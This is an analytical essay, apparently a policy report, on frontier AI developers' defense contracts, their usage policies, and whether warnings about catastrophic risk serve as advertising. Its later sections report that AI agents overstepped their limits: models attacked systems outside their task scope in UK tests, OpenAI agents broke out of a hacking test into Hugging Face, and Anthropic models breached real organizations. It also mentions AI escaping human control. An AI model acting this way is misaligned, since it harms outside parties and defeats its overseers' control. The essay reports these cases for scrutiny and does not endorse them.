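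However, Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy affected the exceptions only by restricting them. They applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, below the level at which the company requires stricter safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The March 2026 page kept this limit, although Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections in May 2025. Read literally, the page excluded that model from the exceptions. Either Anthropic intended this, or it had not updated the page to reflect its newer models.

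Meta and Google appealed to competition between countries instead. The announcements therefore support the arms-race part of Khlaaf and Myers West's charge much better than the part about catastrophe.

This evidence is limited because companies choose the reasons they publish. None of them said that it wanted the money, but that doesn't show that money played no part. Developers could also have gained standing from their warnings in private meetings without repeating them in a policy update. But the strong version of the argument needs some sign that developers chose safety as their pretext, and OpenAI, Meta and Google publicly gave other reasons, whether or not those were pretexts.

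### The policies in late 2026

Google has kept its 2025 text. The company said in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) that the revised principles continued to guide its work.

OpenAI published a statement of national-security principles on July 8, 2026. The statement said that the company's Defense Department contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits are much narrower than the 2024 rule against developing or using weapons. They don't cover a weapon that a human directs, for instance, unless the model also makes a high-stakes decision.

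OpenAI also backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and wrote that companies like it should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Legislation is closer to Starr's division of labor than a rule that OpenAI could write and delete by itself. Supporting legislation also gives the company a reason to have fewer rules of its own while it waits for Congress.

OpenAI's language on surveillance is also open to interpretation. Robson reported in January 2024 that the company's policy did not allow "communications surveillance". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* later described a restriction on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may permit monitoring that the law authorizes. Anthropic's rules had fewer such ambiguities.

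Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It is more explicit about weapons than any earlier version. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones. It still lists "battlefield management" among banned forms of tracking. But the policy also says that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as a whole, and it keeps the clause that lets Anthropic tailor the rules for government customers. The public therefore cannot tell from the policy what Anthropic has allowed a particular agency to do.

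The new policy also contains some ordinary system safety requirements. When a model controls machinery that could injure people, such as a warehouse robot, and no human approves each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must limit things like speed and force. Anthropic publishes only a prohibition for weapons, so if Anthropic relaxed it for a military customer, equivalent protections would have to come from the contract or the military's own testing.

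## What have developers agreed to do for defense agencies?

Since November 2024, frontier developers have agreed to supply the American military with products ranging from a chatbot for paperwork to models that help soldiers respond to drone attacks. The companies and the Defense Department usually announced who had signed and when, but they rarely gave a price, and they described the work in vague phrases like "decision superiority."

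The work falls into roughly five kinds. Office work includes summarizing regulations and drafting contracts. Intelligence analysis means finding out what other people are doing, for instance from intercepted messages. Planning means working out what one's own forces should do and what they will need. In targeting support, a model helps people choose or locate what to strike. In weapon control, the model's output steers or fires the weapon.

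The same general-purpose model can do most of these jobs. A contract that gives an army access to a model may therefore reveal little about how the army will use it, and the army can change that use without a new contract.

### The first partnerships

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services agreed to offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. Anthropic supplied the model, and Amazon supplied the cloud computing. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, supplied the program in which officials would use Claude. In their press release, Anthropic and Palantir said Claude could process large amounts of data, find patterns, speed up document review and help officials make urgent decisions, while officials kept the authority to decide. These uses include office work, intelligence analysis and probably some planning.

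Claude ran in a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6. Impact Levels are the Defense Department's grades for cloud systems, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 6 covers information classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret". Level 7 appears in later deals, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes both levels as suitable for classified information, so Level 7 is presumably for more sensitive material. The grades measure how well a system protects data, not how accurate a model running on it is, so a model on a Level 6 network can still make errors such as dropping a "not" from an intercepted message.

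Palantir's technology chief illustrated the benefits with an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude and Palantir's software, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This is an odd example for intelligence work, because an analyst who passes on the wrong name may never learn of the mistake, whereas an insurer that misprices a policy finds out when the claims arrive and it loses money.

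The release did not include a price, name an agency, or specify how closely Claude could support combat. The exceptions Anthropic had announced that summer covered only foreign intelligence analysis, so any use closer to combat would have depended on terms the companies did not publish.

OpenAI's first well-known weapons-related deal followed on December 4. Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) announced that the companies would work on systems that "detect, assess and respond to" air attacks. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data on drone threats so the models could pull together urgent information and reduce the load on human operators. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the initial focus. The release also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats, and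 shooting one down could kill the people inside.

This is at least targeting support. The companies did not explain what they meant by "respond", so it is unclear whether this also includes weapon control. A hostile drone is property, so OpenAI must have read its ban on destroying property as allowing defensive uses, or as not applying to a model that only advises an operator.

In the release, the companies called a shared commitment to "AI safety and ethics" a cornerstone of the partnership and promised "robust oversight". They did not name an overseer or say how often the models could be wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly cite the release as an example of companies using the word "safety" to reassure people about a military product without evidence. But the companies based their case for urgency on the race with China and did not mention catastrophes caused by AI.

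### The July 2025 awards

Anthropic and OpenAI had made these first deals with other contractors, but in 2025 the Defense Department began signing with the developers directly. In June the department announced a $200 million contract for OpenAI to develop prototypes in both "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Dawn. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's July award was presumably the June one announced again, so adding the two would probably count the same money twice.

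A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under a contract. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are individual requests for work under a broader contract. A company that won few orders could earn far less than $200 million. The four ceilings total $800 million, but CDAO did not say how much of that it had committed or paid.

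The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not specified the missions, although it had previously expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, military campaigns, logistics and data collection.

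Albon also noted that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had recently produced a string of racist and antisemitic comments. xAI still got the same ceiling as Anthropic, which had built much of its reputation on caution. This counts against the idea that warnings about AI earned developers their standing with the Pentagon (claim 2). However, officials may have set equal ceilings for convenience, and CDAO did praise frontier companies in its notice for their work on AI's risks.

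### What the released contracts show

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through its Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover the four July 2025 agreements and some later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes, which have their own procurement rules, to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence.

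The agreements also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and would comment on the department's adoption strategy. Google would report on how America's adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. They would also help the department forecast risks from future models.

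This supports one step in Khlaaf and Myers West's account, in which the military invites developers to help shape how it evaluates and adopts AI. A company that sells models has an interest in what the Pentagon concludes about buying them. Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

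But a safety engineer would also ask for some of this exchange. Test datasets based on military tasks could show how a model handles an intercepted phone call, and developers can hardly make a model fit for a use that the customer won't disclose. The released text does not establish who decides how good a test result must be, a decision Starr wanted to keep away from technologists.

The engineers' role grew in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government staff set up and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. An engineer there might notice that analysts had stopped checking the model's summaries, but might also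 be the person persuading them to use the model more.

All four agreements mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", according to contract language quoted by The Intercept. The phrase appears in a statement of what the Pentagon hoped the collaboration would achieve, not in a list of products. An autonomous system could be an armed drone or a supply truck. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were working in lockstep with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". That may be true, but it goes further than the quoted contract language.

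The government redacted much of the text that would show what developers agreed to do. Later versions of the agreements added products and services for the companies to deliver, but officials redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's February 27 amendment, they redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that they also removed all the text under a heading about testing, evaluating and refining OpenAI's models. Those two sections would probably reveal more about assurance than any other part of the contract.

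The documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. However, the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, and those contracts may include oversight terms.

Some of the released documents may also not be final. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. But OpenAI and the Pentagon say that one version, which included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates", was a draft that officials released by mistake. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If officials released one draft by mistake, they may have released others, so provisions that appear in all four companies' agreements are more reliable evidence than a clause found in a single document.

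### GenAI.mil

The most widely used and most ordinary product is GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial AI models. According to Fortune (2026), it at first offered only a military version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that it would join, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists the intended tasks as summarizing policy documents, drafting and reviewing contracts, writing reports and compliance checklists, and supporting research, planning and administration. The Pentagon calls its version ChatGPT Mil. It is approved at Impact Level 5, which Military Times (2026) describes as a standard for certain sensitive but unclassified information, so staff should not enter secret material into it. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*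 (2026) reported that the launch followed months of security testing, which would not necessarily have checked whether the model summarizes regulations correctly.

OpenAI's announcement gave no price. To explain why it was taking part, the company wrote that it could best help governments use AI "effectively and safely" by joining efforts like GenAI.mil, "where we help shape the technical norms" for government use. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about this influence over standards, which OpenAI presented as a benefit of the deal. However, OpenAI was talking about ordinary safe use, not about catastrophe.

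The Pentagon has mostly measured the platform's success by how many people use it. The platform had one million users after two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (the Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War). By the end of August it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Superiors drive some of that use. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

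The scope of even this unclassified service is a bit unclear. The Pentagon said in May that its staff had used GenAI.mil to deploy hundreds of thousands of agents, but in September another official told Vincent, "I can't build agents". Perhaps different staff have different tools, or the Pentagon uses the word "agent" loosely.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. That morning it named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Anthropic was absent because its negotiations with the Pentagon had collapsed that winter.

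The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said that the military could use the products for "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning administration. The products would combine data and help troops understand what was happening around them and make decisions. These uses could include all five kinds of work. The announcement didn't give prices, contract terms or a list of products.

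The announcement called all eight leading frontier AI companies, which uses the term loosely. Nvidia mostly makes chips, and Oracle and Amazon may have been included mainly to provide computing. OpenAI and SpaceX already had systems in military use, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the agreements extended those systems to everyday operations. So the announcement does not show that eight developers all took on the same new work.

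On July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She complained that Congress had learned almost nothing about them beyond "lawful operational use", and that the Pentagon had offered only user numbers as evidence of success. Many of her questions were about whether the companies had agreed to the same terms. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

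Warren also asked whether the military used AI at any stage of selecting targets, and if so, which tools it used and how it checked the accuracy of their output. She asked about weapons that operate without human control and about analysis of bulk data on Americans, including data the Pentagon buys from commercial sellers. Her last question, which a system safety engineer would probably ask first, was what tests the department runs to compare different companies' models for a particular use.

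Warren suspected that the Pentagon meant to use the models for targeting, partly because Emil Michael, its technology chief, had said the deals would bring "absolute decision superiority". That phrase is weak evidence of targeting because it could also apply to logistics, such as deciding where to send fuel. There is better evidence about targeting elsewhere.

### How close do the deals come to weapons?

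According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing of Iran for work that included "target identification". Claude probably reached Central Command through Palantir's software. If so, an arrangement the companies had advertised in 2024 as help with data and documents grew to include targeting support. Anthropic may not have known the details. When an interviewer asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in a deadly American strike on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

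OpenAI and xAI have since taken over some of that role. Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that the military had moved all its Palantir work off Claude months earlier, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining battlefield data. He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. He didn't say which tasks they used the models for, but the military uses Maven to find targets, among other things.

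Developers' closest known involvement in weapon control is through a contest. In early 2026 the Pentagon selected a team led by Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, to compete in a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the team would use OpenAI's models to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. SpaceX's xAI was to compete separately. The $100 million is the contest's prize money, not a measure of what either company earned.

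If the model mistranslated "do not cross the river" as "cross the river," it would change what the drones do, and if the drones are armed, the error could kill someone. OpenAI can argue that a translator doesn't choose the target, but a hazard analysis would have to cover the model whether or not OpenAI counts it as part of the weapon.

The table shows which kinds of work each deal is known to cover. "Unclear" means the stated purpose is broad enough to include the work but nobody has confirmed it.

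| Deal | Office work | Intelligence analysis | Planning | Targeting support | Weapon control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Reported in 2026 | No sign |
| OpenAI and Anduril, 2024 | No sign | No sign | No sign | Yes, against drones and aircraft | Unclear |
| Four Pentagon awards, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil, from December 2025 | Yes | No sign | Yes | No sign | No sign |
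| Drone-swarm contest, 2026 | No sign | No sign | No sign | Unclear | Close to it |
| Eight classified-network agreements, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably, through Maven | Unclear |

Developers did turn to defense work (claim 3), and the work went beyond paperwork. Much less evidence supports the strongest version of that claim, that developers agreed to let their models control weapons.

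### Agreements since September 2026

Anthropic has lost most of its military business but kept selling to the rest of the government. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would finish by the end of the month. He told CNBC on November 20, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the other uses Anthropic refuses to allow. His statement does not rule out that the department still used Claude for other purposes.

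On October 27, Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported that the agreement gives federal, state and local agencies a 40% discount on Claude, with no minimum spending. It includes systems for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic estimated that the discounts could save the government $1 billion. The agreement does not lift the Pentagon's restrictions on the company.

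The Army also chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, for a pilot called Project Griffin. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* put the pilot's combined value at $2.6 million. The companies are to develop AI agents that help defend Army networks by detecting, diverting and deceiving intruders. The Army has not said whether the agents will use a frontier developer's model.

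## Do warnings of catastrophe advertise a model's value to governments?

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. A regulator may conclude that the company shouldn't sell it to just anyone, while an intelligence agency may conclude that it should get the model before its rivals do. The co-option argument needs something like this to explain how warnings of catastrophe could give developers standing with security agencies (claim 2). Spelled out, the process would run as follows:

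1. A developer, which knows its model better than anyone else, says that the model can do something dangerous.
2. Officials believe it and worry about who will use the model.
3. They see that their own side could use it too, or would need it for defense.
4. They need the developer both as a supplier and as an adviser on how to control the model.
5. If they restrict access to such models, newer companies find it harder to compete with the developer.

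Some warnings advertise a model's value to governments better than others. An army may well want a model that can attack networks or design weapons. It has less use for a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, since the United States has renounced biological weapons, and no use for one that ignores orders. Warnings about loss of control can still suggest that a model is powerful, but they also give a military buyer a good reason not to buy it.

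### Criti-hype and securitization

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, applies the idea to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Campaigners who object that the police could use it to read protesters' feelings concede that it can read feelings. A ban limited to protests would leave employers free to use it in hiring and would make the sellers' claims more believable.

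Vinsel's complaint was about critics who repeat hype. Vice extended it to technology companies' own predictions of doom, which it described as what people tell you "when they're selling something." Unlike most of those critics, a developer has tested its product, so its warning may contain information that outsiders lack, but the developer also has more to gain by exaggerating.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists what companies can gain by talking about existential risk. Doing so makes their products sound powerful, attracts investment, puts executives at the center of policy debates, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It can also steer regulators toward hypothetical future systems and away from "lesser" products already on sale. Most of these gains come from the press, investors and regulators, but in the defense version of the argument, the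 government is also a customer.

In international relations, "securitization" means presenting an issue as a security threat, real or imaginary, to justify exceptional measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, stresses that securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the warning, however influential the speaker. It predicts that abstract threats will be easier to securitize than familiar technologies, because people have no experience that could contradict the warnings. Someone who uses a chatbot for email has seen it make silly mistakes, but few people have watched one attack a power grid. Security agencies can also classify the evidence, which makes a claim harder for outsiders to check.

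Drawing on securitization theory, Guo and Zhang (2026) write in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that stories of existential risk help to mobilize attention, authority and resources. They measured which words appear near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the words most closely associated with "safety" were the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability", and the sectors most central to the network of terms included education, employment and finance. This is some evidence against the idea that catastrophe had come to dominate the official American meaning of safety. However, the texts they name, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, are general policy documents, not weapons contracts.

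### The op-ed

Amodei's co-author on the op-ed that Khlaaf and Myers West cite was Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal on January 6, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027, and that it would be able to finish projects that take people months or years, "such as designing new weapons or curing diseases."

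They mentioned weapon design alongside medicine as something powerful AI could do for its owner. If America led in AI, they wrote, it could "extend American military pre-eminence." If it failed, another country, most likely China, could overtake it. They asked the incoming administration to tighten controls on chip exports, keep the most important data centers in America and allied countries, and use AI in government, including for national defense. They devoted only one sentence to asking officials to assess the threats that AI systems themselves might pose.

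The op-ed reads as a fairly direct advertisement. Anthropic had agreed with Palantir two months earlier to supply Claude to defense agencies, and its chief executive was now advising the government to use AI for defense, though the byline identified him as the head of the company that makes Claude. His main proposal, export controls, would cost chipmakers sales and slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but would cost Anthropic little. Because Amodei and Pottinger never mention extinction or loss of control, their op-ed supports the arms-race half of Khlaaf and Myers West's charge but offers almost no evidence for the other half.

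In early 2025 the White House asked companies what its AI Action Plan should include. Anthropic (2025) replied in March that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026, with "tremendous" consequences for the economy and national security, and asked for "ambitious policy responses." Amazon, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), told the government that policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets" would serve national security best. A company can therefore appeal to national security without warning of catastrophe, and can do so to ask for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this is the main danger of the security framing, because officials who treat AI leadership as a matter of survival will see almost any regulation as a threat.

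### The strategy paper

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines warnings of catastrophe with military advice. Dan Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety advocate, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had recently won a Pentagon contract. They call AI that far surpasses humans "inescapably a matter of national security" and warn of engineered pandemics, attacks on power and water systems, and AI that escapes human control.

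Hendrycks and colleagues, who issue such warnings themselves, also explain why the warnings may fail to restrain anyone. One popular proposal is for countries to pause AI development once tests show that a model has a hazardous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is unrealistic because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities." If they are right, a test result meant to trigger a pause could make a government want the model more, which is the third step of the mechanism.

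Their military advice is to secure drone supplies and bring AI into command and control and cyberattacks. They worry that a human supervisor might click "accept, accept, accept" without thinking, but they suggest that human approval of every small engagement may matter less than approval of severe or escalatory attacks. The passage sets no accuracy standard for small engagements, where mistakes can still harm people. This makes it a better example than the op-ed for Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that catastrophic-risk thinking leads to lower demands on ordinary military AI.

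Other parts of the strategy support the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rivalry could push officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. They recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they want tolerance for AI risk to stay near that figure. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of never giving this kind of number, although Starr would have objected to Compton's because a scientist on the project had picked it. Hendrycks and colleagues also call for mandatory government tests of developers' safeguards.

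*Superintelligence Strategy* would be a strange way to advertise a frontier developer's models. Its central idea is that a country racing toward superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage the project, possibly by bombing its data centers. Wang's company, Scale AI, had more to gain from the sections on military adoption. The three authors had different interests, and the motive of selling to the Pentagon fits Wang much better than Hendrycks.

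### Is securitization inevitable?

A week after the strategy paper appeared, Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, objected to the paper's assumption that national-security agencies would soon play a leading role in AI. He pointed out that the Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian effects, even though OpenAI had stressed the geopolitical ones. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry didn't want the government to take over. Leicht also doubted that systems just reliable enough for business would soon be reliable enough for military operations.

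He thought several groups had reasons to predict securitization anyway. Established developers could use close government ties to keep out newer competitors, and defense contractors could win business. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product would accept rules for a strategic one. The strong version of the co-option argument has to explain why safety organizations with nothing to sell would join in. One possibility is that they used security language to get safety rules, and helped the Pentagon's suppliers as a side effect.

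Leicht worried that enough predictions of this kind would cause securitization. Policy groups would adjust their work to the expected change, and nobody would argue about whether it was a good idea. Afterward, officials could dismiss outside experts for not knowing secret information, and the change would be hard to undo.

The Pentagon signed its agreements with four frontier developers four months later. This fits both the predictions of securitization and Leicht's claim that those predictions helped bring it about, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Leicht has since changed his forecast, apparently more because of the incidents and models of 2026 than because of any op-ed. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *Locked Down* that securitization "will happen" because the national security risks are "very real." He still objects to leaving AI policy to intelligence agencies, and now wants Congress,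 civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share the power.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer both warning about a product and restricting it. In 2026, Anthropic warned that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be dangerous. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

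Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to its model, though the restriction could also be seen as marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound powerful, and it gave every organization outside the program a new reason to want access. According to Leicht, the government then made the restriction stricter than Anthropic wanted, stopping the company when it tried to expand access to Glasswing. He also reports that the administration put such broad export controls on Fable 5, a later and less dangerous Anthropic model, that it was temporarily taken off the market. So even if warnings of danger advertise a model to the government, they can evidently also lead it to block sales to other customers.

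Outside tests support the claim that the model was unusually capable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that an early version had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length, so the true figure could be much higher. Its tasks are not specifically about hacking, which the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests more directly. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported faster progress on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend. Neither organization sells Anthropic's models, although outside testers usually depend on a developer for early access.

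American officials wanted the model. In an August ruling covered by MeriTalk, a federal judge noted that the government kept discussing Mythos for sensitive uses even while it was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Leicht writes that a 2026 executive order gives the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends government networks, the job of deciding which models count as national-security concerns, and sets up a voluntary process for the government to get access before anyone else.

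Some of this interest was defensive. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. An official may need access to a model to learn what it could do to a bank, without wanting to use it as a weapon. It is also unclear whether the agencies were responding to Anthropic's warning, to the outside tests, or to what their own staff saw when they tried the model.

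### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives more support to the charge because its danger rating and its launch came close together. On August 7, 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. On September 3, it began selling Astra and claimed in the launch announcement that the model was state of the art in cybersecurity.

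Within three days, OpenAI had presented the same ability as both a critical danger and a selling point. The two claims are consistent, since an ability can be both dangerous and useful. But to a government buyer, Tuesday's rating would also have served as advertising for Thursday's launch.

OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the full capability, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. These measures delayed work and cost money, but they were a much smaller sacrifice than keeping the whole model off general sale, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

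The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulated environment, the model completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that the real target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the systems it attacked were outside the scope of its task. The Next Web reported a figure of 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result confirms that Astra is capable, but it should alarm a military buyer, because a cyber unit needs to know that a model ordered to attack one network won't also attack others, such as a hospital's.

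### When agents broke into real systems

Khlaaf and Myers West called existential risks "speculative" in 2025 and objected that claims about dangerous capabilities rested on hypothetical scenarios. That objection is now much weaker for cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests.

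Part of Khlaaf and Myers West's objection still holds. A model's ability to break into a company does not show that it can cause human extinction or help a beginner make a pandemic virus. Each of those claims needs separate evidence. They could also point out that these were failures of ordinary system safety. Anyone competently analyzing the hazards of a hacking test would ask what happens if the agents get out, and would require a barrier that doesn't depend on the agents' good behavior. The incidents support the developers' warnings about capability, but they also give outsiders less reason to trust the developers' engineering.

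A warning can be both true and self-serving. A company may issue an accurate warning because it is worried, then find that the warning attracts customers. It may also hope for those customers from the start and still be right about the danger. Evidence that a model can break into networks rebuts the charge that its maker invented the threat, but not the charge that the maker profits from announcing it.

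### Telling a warning from an advertisement

Motives are hard to observe, but a warning is more believable if the speaker loses something by giving it, if outsiders can check it, and if the speaker delays sales because of it. The table shows the results of these tests for the four cases.

| Case | Cost to the speaker | Outside check | Delayed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed | Little for Anthropic | None for its forecast about 2027 | No |
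| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Little for Scale AI | Partial: recent tests bear on hacking, not on superintelligence | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Lost sales to the general public | METR on long tasks, the UK institute on cyber progress | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stricter controls and paused work | The UK institute's simulated attacks | By weeks, with some functions still restricted |

The two product warnings do better than the two policy documents. This makes sense because a company may have to change its plans because of an existing model's rating, whereas a forecast about superintelligence doesn't commit whoever makes it to anything.

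Cost is the least reliable of these tests because a company may accept lost sales as an investment. Restricting access could earn back that revenue if it leads to a close relationship with the government that keeps out competitors. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes this explanation less convincing in its case, although the company may have hoped for a benefit it didn't get. Outside checks can establish that a warning is accurate without revealing why the company gave it.

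A warning that a model is dangerously powerful makes the product look valuable, but a warning that it is unreliable does not. Amodei's statement that current systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons discouraged a use that his customer wanted to keep open. OpenAI gave a similar signal in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorized tasks in internal tests.

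## How does a model made for government differ from the public one?

A "military version" of a model can be the public model with different settings or a model the developer trained separately. This matters for assurance because test results for the public model may not hold for the military version.

### Where the limits sit

Suppose an analyst asks the message summarizer to condense an intercepted conversation about planting a bomb. Any of five things could stand in the way:

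- Training: the developer has taught the model to decline certain requests, and it may mistake this one for a request for help with a bombing.
- Filters: separate programs check what goes into the model and what comes out. One of them may block the summary, and the analyst gets an empty reply.
- Operator instructions: whoever set up the system may have told the model to handle only supply questions.
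- Usage policy: the developer's general rules may forbid the use, even if nothing in the software prevents it.
- Contract: the terms for this customer may add to those rules or relax them.

Training, filters and instructions affect each request as it arrives, while a policy or contract works only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it. That is harder on a classified network that the developer may not be able to monitor.

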